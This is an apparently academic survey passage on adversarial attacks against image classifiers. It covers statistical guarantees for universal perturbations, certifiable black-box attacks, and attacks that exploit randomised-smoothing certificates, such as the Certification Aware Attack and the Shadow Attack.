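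Other research also suggests that an attacker's optimisation method can matter a good deal. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that changing the optimisation scheme produced stronger universal perturbations than earlier gradient methods, regardless of the number of training images.

The bound is the least likely source of the gain, because it only sets the sample size. Running SGD with 738 transformations per step would show how much the larger sample matters. Running RobustUAP with a fixed number of updates per batch and no checks would show whether the robustness estimates improve the perturbation or only add computing time.

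## Whether the guarantee survives the optimisation

An attacker who optimises a perturbation usually tests it many times during the search and keeps a version that passes. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single test of a perturbation chosen beforehand, so its 95% confidence does not automatically apply to the test that ended the search.

### Why a passing result tends to be too high

RobustUAP checks its perturbation after every update on a batch, up to 40 times, and stops when at least 702 of 738 transformed copies pass the threshold. Suppose the search stalls and the true robust success rate on the batch stays at 93%. A single check would still show 95% or more about 1.1% of the time. Over 40 checks with new draws, the chance of at least one such result is about 37%. If that happens, the loop ends and leaves the attacker with an estimate at least two percentage points too high.

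The error is unlikely to be much larger than that. With 738 draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a perturbation with a true rate of 90% would pass fewer than one in three million checks. Xu and Singh's reported running time allows fewer than 200 checks, and the chance that such a perturbation passes any of 200 is below 0.01%. Hoeffding's margin of 5 points is wide enough to cover the bias here.

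With fewer draws per check, the guarantee would not survive the optimisation. If each check used 103 draws, a perturbation with a true rate of 90% would pass at least one of 40 checks about 86% of the time.

The success rates that Xu and Singh published do not have this bias, because they tested each finished perturbation on 1,000 test images with new transformations.

### Testing once, after the search

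The simplest remedy is to stop changing the perturbation, draw 738 new transformations and report the result whatever it is. The search can then use any number of rough checks.

Randomised smoothing separates the two steps in the same way, using one set of noisy copies to guess the winning label and another to certify it. Cohen and colleagues prove that a wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate. A label that is not the winner has a true probability of at most one half, so its lower limit will almost always be at most one half too, and the procedure abstains. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses the same two steps. Likewise, an attacker who picks a poor perturbation will usually get a low final estimate rather than a false guarantee.

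The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker rejects the final result, resumes the search and tests again. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the same problem for defenders. If 100,000 noisy copies are too few to certify an image, the analyst has already used up the allowed probability of error and cannot run another test without exceeding it. Anyone who may need several tests has to account for them in advance.

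### Dividing the error chance among the checks

The chance that at least one of K checks is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate error chances. This is the union bound. To keep the total at φ, the attacker can allow each check an error chance of φ/K, which changes the sample size to

n ≥ ln(2K/φ) / (2ψ²)

For an accuracy level of 0.05 and a total error chance of 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

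| Checks planned | Draws per check | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2,120,000 |

The correction works even though each perturbation depends on the results of earlier checks, provided that every check uses new draws. An attacker who does not know how many checks the search will need can give check k an error probability of φ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most φ, however long the search runs. The hundredth check then needs 2,582 draws.

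Correcting for 100 checks raises each from 738 draws to 1,659, which adds 92,100 draws in total, whereas a single final test adds only 738. The correction is mainly useful when the attacker wants every intermediate estimate to be reliable.

### Adding draws until the estimate is precise enough

An attacker might fix the perturbation but not the number of draws, and keep drawing until the interval is narrow enough or its lower end exceeds a target. A confidence sequence allows this by giving an interval after every draw, with a chance of at most φ that any of the intervals misses the true rate.

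Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that, for outcomes of 0 or 1, has the margin

0.85 · √( [ ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/φ) ] / n )

At 738 draws and φ = 0.05, this margin is 7.6 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 1,717 draws. With the same 738 draws, the ordinary Hoeffding margin is 5 points, and the adaptive inequality that Zhang and colleagues use in *PRoA* gives 9.0. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also reviews asymptotic confidence sequences, which extend intervals based on the central limit theorem and so rely on a large-sample approximation.

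The wider margin can be worthwhile when the answer is clear early, because sampling can then stop. Voráček notes that ten noisy copies may be enough to show that smoothing cannot certify an image, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. One of Voráček's methods recalculates the interval only when the number of copies has doubled, and splits the allowed chance of error among these updates using the k(k + 1) rule. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses either a confidence sequence or a union-bound correction to estimate the gap between the winning score and the runner-up.

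A confidence sequence allows the number of draws to change, but not the perturbation. Howard and colleagues let the true rate vary from draw to draw, but their intervals then describe its average over all the draws so far. If a perturbation's true rate rose from 40% to 96% during the search, the interval would describe an average over weak early versions and strong later ones. To certify the latest version, the attacker has to start a new sequence for it.

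### The test images are also a sample

The 738 transformations test a perturbation on a fixed set of images, so drawing more of them does not show how it performs on other images. With 1,000 test images, Hoeffding's margin for the universal success rate of one transformed copy of the perturbation is √(ln(40)/2000), or 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A copy that changes the labels of 620 test images passes a 60% threshold, but it might change only 58% of labels across all similar photographs.

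These errors do not average out over the transformations, because every copy is tested on the same images. If those images happen to be easy to attack, they raise all the success rates.

The effect is largest when many copies lie close to the threshold. On the hardest ImageNet mixture, RobustUAP's robust success rate falls from 86.4% to 59.2% when the threshold rises from 60% to 70%. If the test images overstated every copy's success by 4.3 points, the true rate at the 60% threshold would be about 12 points lower by linear interpolation, more than twice the 5-point margin for sampling transformations.

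The guarantee can be extended to new images. For any one transformation, the success rate on m random test images exceeds the universal success rate by at least ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). With 1,000 images and ε = 0.06, this bound is 0.00075, so on average over all possible test sets, at most 0.075% of transformations have rates overstated by that much. A non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of transformations have rates overstated by that much on the actual test set.

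An attacker can therefore lower the threshold by 6 points, subtract 1.5 points from the robust success rate, and apply the result to new images from the same source. Xu and Singh's estimate for random noise was 96.1% at a threshold of 80%. If that estimate came from 738 draws, at least 89.6% of noise draws would change more than 74% of labels on new images. This bound holds with 90% confidence, because the images and the noise draws each add a 5% chance of error.

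More images would narrow the gap. With 50,000 images, the margin for a single copy is 0.6 points, but testing 738 copies on all of them would take about 16 hours at the speed Xu and Singh report. The checks inside RobustUAP's loop use batches of only 32 images, which would give a margin of 24 points. Even that margin is too optimistic, because the search has just fitted the perturbation to those images.

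### Using the same images repeatedly

A computer can easily produce new random angles, but test images are limited, so researchers tend to reuse them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading this can be. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each. A classifier built from those attributes was right over 63% of the time on the same test set.

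An attacker who adjusts a perturbation after each check against the test images risks the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues propose limiting how much each check reveals. If the attacker learns only whether the perturbation passed, and stops at the first pass, then before any given check they have seen only failures. The test images have had no other influence on the perturbation, so the union bound applies even though every check uses the same images. For 100 checks, 1,659 images are enough to keep every measured average success rate within 5 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence.

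If the search continues after a pass, more histories are possible and the test set has to be larger. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, 5,297 images are enough for 100 checks with up to five passes, assuming the search computes its gradients on other images.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method that returns numbers. It compares the score on the training data with the score on the test data. If they are close, it returns the training score; otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. In their experiment, this prevented the false result of 63%.

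### Which transformations the guarantee covers

Xu and Singh claim their 5-point guarantee only for uniform random noise. Their theorem assumes a probability density, but the sampling bound holds without one. For example, a horizontal flip applied with probability one half has no density, but the number of successes still follows a binomial distribution. The bound also holds for simulated fog if the program generates each fog pattern independently and by the same rule.

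The guarantee no longer holds when the transformations in use follow a different distribution from those in the test. But if no transformation is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most M times the rate in the test.

For the loose sticker in the earlier example, M is 5, so a 5% failure rate in the test could rise to at most 25%, which is the rate reached in that example. If the sticker could also hang at 15 degrees, which the test did not include, M would be infinite and the test would give no limit on the failure rate.

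Choosing which distribution to report after seeing several results is another form of selection. Xu and Singh tested the perturbation they trained on fog against 17 kinds of change. They would need 1,305 draws for each kind to have 95% joint confidence that all 17 measured rates are within 5 percentage points of the true rates.

### The missing norm check

Xu and Singh define a success as a transformed perturbation that changes enough labels and stays within the norm limit. Their published estimator checks only the labels, so it may overstate the robust success rate.

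Random noise could push a perturbation over the size limit. Noise of up to 0.3 in each entry adds an average of 0.03 per entry to the squared norm. Inception-v3 normally takes 268,203 input values, so a perturbation with a norm of 100 would grow to about 134 if the noise and the limit use the same scale. Almost every noisy copy would then exceed the limit of 100. If copies had to stay within that limit to count as successes, the robust success rate would be close to zero instead of 96.1%. The 96.1% would still be a valid estimate of how often noisy copies change more than 80% of the labels, regardless of their size.

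The effect on the other transformations is harder to judge. The perturbations Xu and Singh display have norms of at least 99.7, so raising the contrast by slightly more than 0.3% can push them over the limit. Rotation tends to reduce the norm, because software averages neighbouring values when it rotates a pattern. Xu and Singh do not report how many copies exceeded the limit.

Their conference paper adds to the confusion by also including the limit in its definition of the neighbourhood the copies come from. Under that definition, the estimator should replace oversized copies with new draws rather than count them as failures. Either rule would be easy to add, and the sampling bound would hold for both.

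### How many draws the published rates reflect

Three of Xu and Singh's tables give their figures for random noise, their main results, and their results at thresholds of 50% and 70%. All 100 percentages in these tables match a whole number out of 103. Only about one in ten percentages with one decimal place does so, which makes coincidence implausible. Some of the values, including 1.0%, 2.9% and 97.1%, cannot come from 738 draws. Xu and Singh's preprint has the same figures and also gives the number of draws as 738.

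This is an inference from rounded figures, and neither version of the paper explains the pattern. Xu and Singh may have used fewer draws for the final tests than for the optimisation, or calculated these tables from part of their data. Not all of their other tables follow the pattern. For example, the results for transfer between networks include 73.1%, which does not correspond to a whole number out of either 103 or 738 and may be an average of several runs.

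If RobustUAP's 86.4% on the hardest ImageNet mixture came from 103 draws, Hoeffding's margin of 13.4 points would put its lower limit at 73.0%, although the exact one-sided limit is about 80%. Its lead of 23.3 points over stochastic gradient descent would still be about four standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of transformations. On two-pixel shifts, however, its one-point lead would be a difference of one success, 100 against 99.

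## Moving a whole distribution of adversarial examples under a guarantee

RobustUAP uses its sampling bound only to decide how many transformations to draw. The certifiable black-box attack that Hong and colleagues presented in 2024 uses its bound to determine how far it can move at each step. This attack uses only the classifier's labels, not its gradients or scores.

The attack produces a distribution of altered images instead of a single one. Each sample is a fixed centre x′ plus random noise ε, usually Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Given an image x with true label y, the attacker chooses a probability p and looks for a centre that satisfies

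Pr over ε of [ f(x′ + ε) ≠ y ] ≥ p

If x is the panda photograph and p is 90%, at least nine in ten noisy copies of x′ must get a label other than "panda". The wrong labels need not all be the same.

The definition does not limit the distance between x′ and x, so a photograph of a gibbon would usually satisfy it. The attack therefore starts from any centre that meets the threshold p and moves it towards x while keeping the guaranteed rate at or above p.

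### A starting point that meets the threshold

To test a centre, the attacker draws a batch of noisy copies, counts how many the model misclassifies, and computes p_adv, the exact one-sided lower confidence limit on the misclassification rate. Hong and colleagues set the error probability for this limit to 0.001. The centre qualifies if p_adv is at least p.

The batch size limits which thresholds the attack can reach. With 50 copies, 14 wrong labels are enough to certify a rate of 10%, but even if all 50 labels are wrong, the certified rate is only 87.1%. A threshold of 90% therefore needs a larger batch. With 1,000 copies, about 930 must get a wrong label to certify that rate.

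Hong and colleagues find the starting centre in one of two ways. The first is a binary search. They generate images with random pixel values until one meets the threshold, then repeatedly test the midpoint between a centre that qualifies and a point that fails, which at first is x. If the midpoint qualifies, it replaces the centre, and otherwise it replaces the failing point. The second method uses a separate, pre-trained network. It changes x to move this network's internal features as far as possible from those of the original image, and allows larger changes until the target classifier mislabels enough noisy copies. This works to the extent that changes that disturb one network also disturb another.

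### The shift theorem

If a centre has passed the test and the attacker moves it by a vector δ, the half-space argument behind randomised smoothing bounds how much the misclassification rate can fall. Smoothing uses this argument to protect one label, such as "panda", whereas here the protected label is "wrong", which combines every label except y.

As with smoothing, the worst case is a move straight towards a flat boundary, here between wrong and correct labels. Even then, the misclassification rate after the move is at least

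Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For the attack, this lower bound must be at least p. Because Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function, the attacker can apply it to both sides and rearrange:

‖δ‖ ≤ σ · [ Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p) ]

With σ = 0.25, p_adv = 0.99 and p = 0.90, the two inverse values are 2.33 and 1.28, so the centre can move up to 0.26 in any direction and at least 90% of the copies around it will still get a wrong label. The attacker knows this without classifying any of the new copies.

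If p is 50%, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero and the rule becomes the formula for smoothing's certified radius. An attacker who requires 90% gets a shorter distance, 0.26 instead of 0.58 in the example, because the rate can fall less before it reaches p.

Noisy pixel values can fall outside the range that an image file allows, so Hong and colleagues clip their samples to that range. The theorem still holds because clipping can be treated as the classifier's first step, and the half-space argument applies to any classifier.

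Hong and colleagues also prove a version for any noise with a continuous density. It replaces the half-space with the set of images where the ratio of the shifted density to the original one is lowest. For most kinds of noise this has no simple formula, so they estimate the distribution of the ratio from random draws. Their confidence formula for one shift is

(1 − α) · (1 − 2 · exp(−2NΔ²))²

where α is the error chance of p_adv, N the number of draws and Δ the allowed error in each of two estimated distributions. With 1,000 draws and Δ = 0.05, the confidence is 97.2%. With Δ = 0.01, the formula gives no useful guarantee, although the attack tries to bring the estimated rate to within 0.01 of p. More draws would solve the problem cheaply, because computing density ratios does not require running the classifier. Gaussian noise avoids it altogether if the attacker uses the exact formula.

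### Many short moves

Each shift is short because the guarantee must hold even for the worst possible classifier, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Real networks seldom have such a boundary, so the misclassification rate usually falls less than the theorem allows. The attacker can then draw a new batch at the new centre and calculate another shift. For example, if the new lower limit on the misclassification rate is 97%, the centre can move another 0.15.

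The theorem limits only the distance, so the attacker can choose the direction. If every copy in the batch gets a wrong label, the centre moves straight towards the original image. Otherwise, the method looks for a direction that still leads towards the original but is as close as possible to perpendicular to the lines from the centre to the correctly labelled copies. The process stops when p_adv reaches p, when the next shift would be very short, or after 72 shifts.

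Each batch has an error chance of 0.1%, so by the union bound, 17 batches have a combined error chance of at most 1.7%. Hong and colleagues' formula covers only one shift. The new draws are essential because earlier results determined where the centre went.

### Certified success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hong and colleagues measure "certified accuracy", the share of test images for which the attack finds a distribution with p_adv of at least p. A high value is good for the attacker, so "certified success rate" is a clearer name. The table gives their results for p = 90% on networks without a defence. Distances are L2 norms, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

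| Dataset | Noise σ | Certified success rate | Distance from original to centre | Distance from original to samples | Batches per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 94.17% | 3.96 | 7.39 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 91.21% | 2.34 | 12.95 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 90.00% | 0.43 | 19.41 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 99.80% | 16.78 | 41.80 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 99.60% | 16.78 | 87.47 | 17.0 |
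| ImageNet | 0.50 | 100.00% | 2.27 | 135.47 | 8.3 |

At σ = 0.25, the attack found a qualifying distribution for 91.21% of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier mislabels at least 90% of samples from each of these distributions, though the lower bound used to establish that 90% has a one-in-1,000 chance of being too high each time it is estimated. Ignoring sampling error, one sample drawn from the distribution for a random test image will therefore be mislabeled at least 82% of the time.

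Larger noise generally lets the centre stay closer to the original image, though on ImageNet the centre's distance fell only at the highest noise level. Larger noise also reduces the number of batches, because the permitted shift is proportional to σ. Each batch in these tests contained 500 or 1,000 copies, so at σ = 0.25 an attack on one CIFAR-10 image took roughly 7,000 to 14,000 classifications.

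Raising the threshold p makes the attack harder. When Hong and colleagues raised it from 50% to 95% on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the certified success rate fell from 97.17% to 90.37%, the centre's average distance grew from 1.63 to 2.65, and the number of batches rose from 9.3 to 15.9. On ImageNet the success rate stayed close to 100%, but the centre's distance grew from 9.89 to 19.98. They suggest that ImageNet is easier to attack because 999 of its 1,000 labels count as wrong, or because its images have more pixels.

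Most failures on CIFAR-10 seem to come from the search for a starting centre. With access to the network's gradients, Hong and colleagues used a search similar to PGD and certified 100% of images, compared with 92.54% without gradients.

The rate may also include images that the network misclassified before the attack, because any label other than the true one counts as a success. In some of Hong and colleagues' other ImageNet tests, a ResNet-18 mislabelled 32.1% of images without an attack.

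### How much of the success comes from noise

The samples in these tests are very noisy. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 levels on the usual scale of 255, and the average ImageNet sample lay at an L2 distance of 87.47 from its original, about 32 times the norm of the panda perturbation. A person might still recognise the picture but would certainly notice the noise.

Moving the centre closer to the original barely reduces the samples' distance from the original. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the line between the original and the centre, so the squared lengths add, and the noise makes up most of the sum. Lowering p from 95% to 50% on ImageNet halved the centre's distance but reduced the samples' distance only from 88.42 to 85.88.

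Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of the shifts separately, again with σ = 0.25 and p = 90%. After the search that uses a separate network, shifting reduced the centre's distance from 1.35 to 0.49 but the samples' distance only from 11.46 to 11.20. These figures are lower than the main CIFAR-10 results for the same σ and p, and Hong and colleagues do not explain why.

Noise this strong makes ordinary networks fail without any attack, and the shift theorem gives a lower bound on how often. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.50, the average centre was only 0.43 from the original image. For an image at that distance, moving the centre back to the original still leaves at least Φ(1.28 − 0.43/0.50), or 66%, of noisy copies misclassified. The algorithm can even return the original image as the centre, which counts as a certified success although the attack has added only noise.

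Separating the two effects would require counting how many original images already meet the threshold when the noise is centred on them. Hong and colleagues do not report this count, but one experiment suggests it would be high. When they attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on images with the same noise of σ = 0.25, the certified success rate fell only from 91.21% to 87.20%, but the centre's average distance rose from 2.34 to 11.84. Even before any noise is added, a displacement of 11.84 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 54 levels out of 255.

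Hong and colleagues conclude from this result that randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 could certify at most 12.80% of images, the share that the attack failed to certify. This does not follow, because a smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers only perturbations smaller than 0.5. An adversarial distribution centred 11.84 away from the same image does not contradict it. A certified success rate therefore means little without the distance at which the attack achieved it.

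### Ways to make the samples less noisy

A diffusion model can remove much of the noise from the samples. Hong and colleagues treat the denoiser as part of the classifier, so the shift theorem still applies and the guarantee covers the denoised images. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, denoising reduced the samples' average distance from 12.95 to 9.04, while the certified success rate stayed at about 91%. But the centre had to move 10.38 from the original instead of 2.34, and the number of batches doubled to 30.9. The improvement was larger on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where the distance fell from 24.32 to 8.48.

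The kind of noise also affects the distance. Cauchy noise, which barely changes most pixel values but drastically changes a few, reduced the samples' distance to 7.82 on CIFAR-10 and 46.18 on full-size ImageNet images. It needed more than twice as many batches as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on ImageNet. Hong and colleagues say they gave all the noise types the same variance, but a Cauchy distribution has no finite variance. Its rare, enormous values dominate any measured average, and clipping pixel values to the allowed range removes most of that size. The smaller distance may therefore mean only that the images contained less noise.

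### Comparisons with attacks that have no guarantee

Hong and colleagues also report high success rates against several published defences, including networks trained on adversarial examples. Those tests used much weaker noise (σ = 0.025), but a threshold of only 10% and batches of 50 copies. In their systematic tests, a 90% guarantee appears only with σ of 0.10 or more, so Hong and colleagues do not show a strong guarantee with faint noise.

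In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the binary-search version of this attack with their own method, DPAttack. DPAttack also uses only the model's labels, but it searches for a single adversarial image. It builds an initial pattern from the frequencies in the original photograph, then reverses the signs of parts of the pattern and keeps the changes that bring the decision boundary closer. The paper's theory concerns the efficiency of this search and does not guarantee how often noisy copies of the result will succeed.

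On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, both attacks succeeded on 100% of images in three test settings. The certifiable attack used an average of 603 classifications per image, and DPAttack used between 16 and 29. DPAttack's images were also slightly closer to the originals, at distances of 28.2 to 31.3, compared with 32.2 to 33.0 for the certifiable attack.

The gap depends on which version of the certifiable attack is used for comparison. Liu and colleagues chose the binary-search version because, like DPAttack, it does not use a separate network. In Hong and colleagues' own tests in these settings, the version with a separate network took about 150 classifications and produced samples at a distance of about 14, less than half that of DPAttack's images. It left the classifier with 1.4% to 1.7% accuracy, so the attack failed on a few images.

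The certifiable attack's 100% success rate cannot come from its guarantee, which was for only 10%. Hong and colleagues let the attacker draw and test samples until one works, and they count these extra tests in the total. The figure of 603 is probably 12 batches of 50 copies plus about three tested samples, which would mean that roughly one sample in three succeeded. An attacker who needs just one adversarial image and can test it therefore gains little from the certificate. The certificate is more useful to someone who wants many different samples with a known minimum success rate.

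### Distributions defined by a formula

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues also treat adversarial examples as samples from a distribution, but they do not certify a success rate. They define the density at an image z as proportional to

exp( c · L(z, y) ) · exp( −b · ‖z − x‖² )

where L is the classifier's loss, and b and c are positive constants. The density is highest where the loss is large and z is close to the original image x. They draw samples by following the gradient with added random noise, a procedure called Langevin dynamics.

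Zhang and colleagues use this distribution for defence. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness in terms of how different the two factors are when each is treated as a distribution. Substituting their definitions reduces the bound to a simpler statement about random noise:

Pr( error ) ≤ (average loss on noisy copies) / (smallest loss on any misclassified image)

With cross-entropy loss, the denominator is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because a classifier that mislabels an image assigns the true label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.07 would therefore limit the error rate to about 10%.

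Improving the bound means lowering the average loss on noisy copies of each training image. Zhang and colleagues estimate that average from adversarial samples, giving less weight to those with the highest loss. They report that training this way consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

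## Attacks that exploit the defender's own certificate

In the certifiable black-box attack, the attacker samples the classifier to find how far the centre can safely move. A defender who uses randomised smoothing already computes a similar distance, the certified radius, and the system may show it to users with the label.

An attacker can use the certified radius to help find a small perturbation that changes the label. An attacker can also look for an altered image that receives both a wrong label and a large radius, which makes the error appear well supported.

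### Stepping out of one ball and back inside another

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the first approach, the Certification Aware Attack, in *Et Tu Certifications*. If the classifier labels an image "panda" with a certified radius of 0.5, no image closer than 0.5 has another label, so the attacker skips that region by making each step slightly longer than the current radius. Once the label has changed to "gibbon", every image within the new certified radius is guaranteed to be labelled "gibbon" too. The attacker can then move back towards the original image by slightly less than that radius and keep the wrong label.

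An invented example in one dimension shows both stages. The original image is at 0, and the smoothed classifier has a boundary at 1.0, labeling every point below it "panda" and every point above it "gibbon". The attacker does not know where the boundary is. The certified radius is always half the distance to the boundary. Forward steps are 10% longer than the radius, with a minimum of 0.3, and backward steps are 10% shorter.

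| Position | Label | Certified radius | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | panda | 0.500 | forward 0.550 |
| 0.550 | panda | 0.225 | forward 0.300 |
| 0.850 | panda | 0.075 | forward 0.300 |
| 1.150 | gibbon | 0.075 | back 0.068 |
| 1.083 | gibbon | 0.041 | back 0.037 |
| 1.045 | gibbon | 0.023 | back 0.020 |
| 1.025 | gibbon | 0.012 | |

The attacker crosses the boundary in three steps, overshoots by 0.15, and then reduces the overshoot to 0.025. Without the minimum step, each forward move would cover 55% of the remaining distance and the attacker would never cross. If the certificate gave the exact distance to the boundary, the first step would cross it.

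With images, the attacker must also choose a direction. In the first stage, Cullen and colleagues follow the gradient that narrows the gap between the vote shares of the two leading labels. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so they replace each vote with a smooth approximation. A step that leaves the certified ball may still produce an image classified as "panda", because the decision boundary may be far away in that direction. In the second stage, the attacker moves straight towards the original image.

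The method also uses the balls from earlier steps. A forward step must end outside every earlier "panda" ball, and a backward step may go as far as the edge of any earlier ball with a wrong label. The backward steps keep the first wrong label the attack finds, so they can miss a closer image with a different wrong label.

This second stage resembles the shifts in Hong and colleagues' attack, which also move towards the original by a guaranteed distance. Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, while Cullen and colleagues' covers the majority vote on a single image. Cullen and colleagues allow a 0.005 chance of error in each radius they compute. An incorrect radius does little harm to the attacker, who sees the label after every step and can keep the last image that fooled the classifier.

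### Smaller perturbations, but not always more successes

Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed ResNet-18 networks. They looked for adversarial images with a certified radius above zero, because a system would probably flag an image it could not certify. For each of the main attacks, they tried a range of settings. Of the settings that succeeded on more than 90% of images, they chose the one with the smallest perturbations relative to the certified radius. If none did, they chose the one with the highest success rate.

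The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), its closest competitor. Sizes are median L2 norms over successful attacks. The "smallest" columns give the share of images on which each attack found the smallest perturbation of all the methods tested.

| Dataset and noise σ | Success, certification aware | Success, PGD | Median size, certification aware | Median size, PGD | Smallest, certification aware | Smallest, PGD |
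|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 73% | 19% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 87% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 92% | 3% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 84% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 63% | 35% |

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the Certification Aware Attack and PGD succeeded about equally often, so their perturbation sizes are easy to compare. The Certification Aware Attack's median perturbation was 10% smaller than PGD's, and it found the smallest perturbation on 87% of images. It was also faster, taking a median of 0.53 seconds per image compared with 2.17 for PGD.

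The ImageNet medians are harder to interpret because the two attacks' medians cover different sets of images. PGD's median may include images that need large perturbations and on which the Certification Aware Attack failed. Measuring each perturbation against the image's certified radius partly corrects for this. At σ = 0.5, the median perturbation was 127% larger than the radius for the Certification Aware Attack and 211% larger for PGD.

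The 84% in the "smallest" column appears to be a share of only the ImageNet images on which every attack succeeded, based on the formula Cullen and colleagues give. It cannot be a share of all the images that at least one attack changed. If the success rates describe the same images, PGD changed 82% of them and the Certification Aware Attack changed 63%, so the latter's share could be at most 77%. Cullen and colleagues also chose PGD's ImageNet settings using only 50 images, compared with 500 for their own attack. They suggest that a wider range of step sizes might raise their attack's success rate on ImageNet.

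The other attacks produced much larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median sizes were 2.44 for DeepFool, 3.13 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 4.00 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack takes the perturbation size as a setting, and it was too slow for Cullen and colleagues to try many sizes, so its median partly reflects the sizes they chose.

The experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from the certificate. An attacker can also shrink a successful perturbation using only the model's predicted labels, by testing points on the line back to the original input and keeping the closest one the model still misclassifies. Comparing the certificate-based attack with PGD followed by this search would show how much the certified radius adds, but Cullen and colleagues did not do this.

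The advantage was also less consistent on networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the Certification Aware Attack succeeded on 59% of images and PGD on 98%. Among the images compared, the Certification Aware Attack found the smallest perturbation on 43% and PGD on 39%. The certified radii of these networks were about a tenth as large as in the main tests. A ball that small rules out little of the search space, which may be why the certificates helped less.

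Defenders can also use the attack to check how tight their certificates are. The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial image, and the size of any successful perturbation is an upper limit. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation was 56% larger than the radius at both noise levels. So for a typical image on which the attack succeeded, the nearest adversarial image is between 1 and 1.56 times the certified radius away.

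Cullen and colleagues also tested their attack on a small MNIST network certified by interval bounds, which limit the network's outputs without random sampling. Their attack again gained an advantage over PGD by using the certificate. They conclude that the risk does not depend on how the defender computes the certificate. The attack's two stages require only a true radius, which supports this conclusion, but the experimental evidence is thin. They tested one small network against one competing attack and did not fully explore the settings of either.

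### Why a large false certificate needs a larger perturbation

An attacker who wants a wrong label with a large radius has to move further than one who only wants to change the label. Suppose the original image x is certified as "panda" with radius r₀, and the altered image x′ is certified as "gibbon" with radius r₁. Their balls cannot overlap, because any image in both would need two labels. Therefore

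‖x′ − x‖ ≥ r₀ + r₁

The Certification Aware Attack makes only a small change to the input, which limits r₁, the certified radius of the altered input. Certificate spoofing instead aims for a false certificate with a large radius, which requires a larger change. For example, if a panda photograph has a certified radius of 0.4, an attacker who wants a false certificate with a radius of 1.2 must change the photograph by at least 1.6, the sum of the two radii. The difficulty is making such a large change hard to notice.

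### Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced the first attack of this kind. Their Shadow Attack places no fixed limit on the perturbation's norm. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

L(δ) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · V(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ)

L is the average loss for a chosen wrong label over many noisy copies of the altered image. When this loss is low, most copies receive the same wrong label, so the smoothed classifier certifies a large radius. The other three terms make the change look natural. C penalises a large average change in colour, V penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights λ set the relative importance of the terms.

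Smoothly darkening or lightening an image keeps all three penalties fairly low but can still produce a change with a large norm. Changing each of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture by 9 levels out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 13.7, far beyond the usual certified radii.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the certified radii of natural images with those of their attack images, which had wrong labels.

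| Dataset | Noise σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

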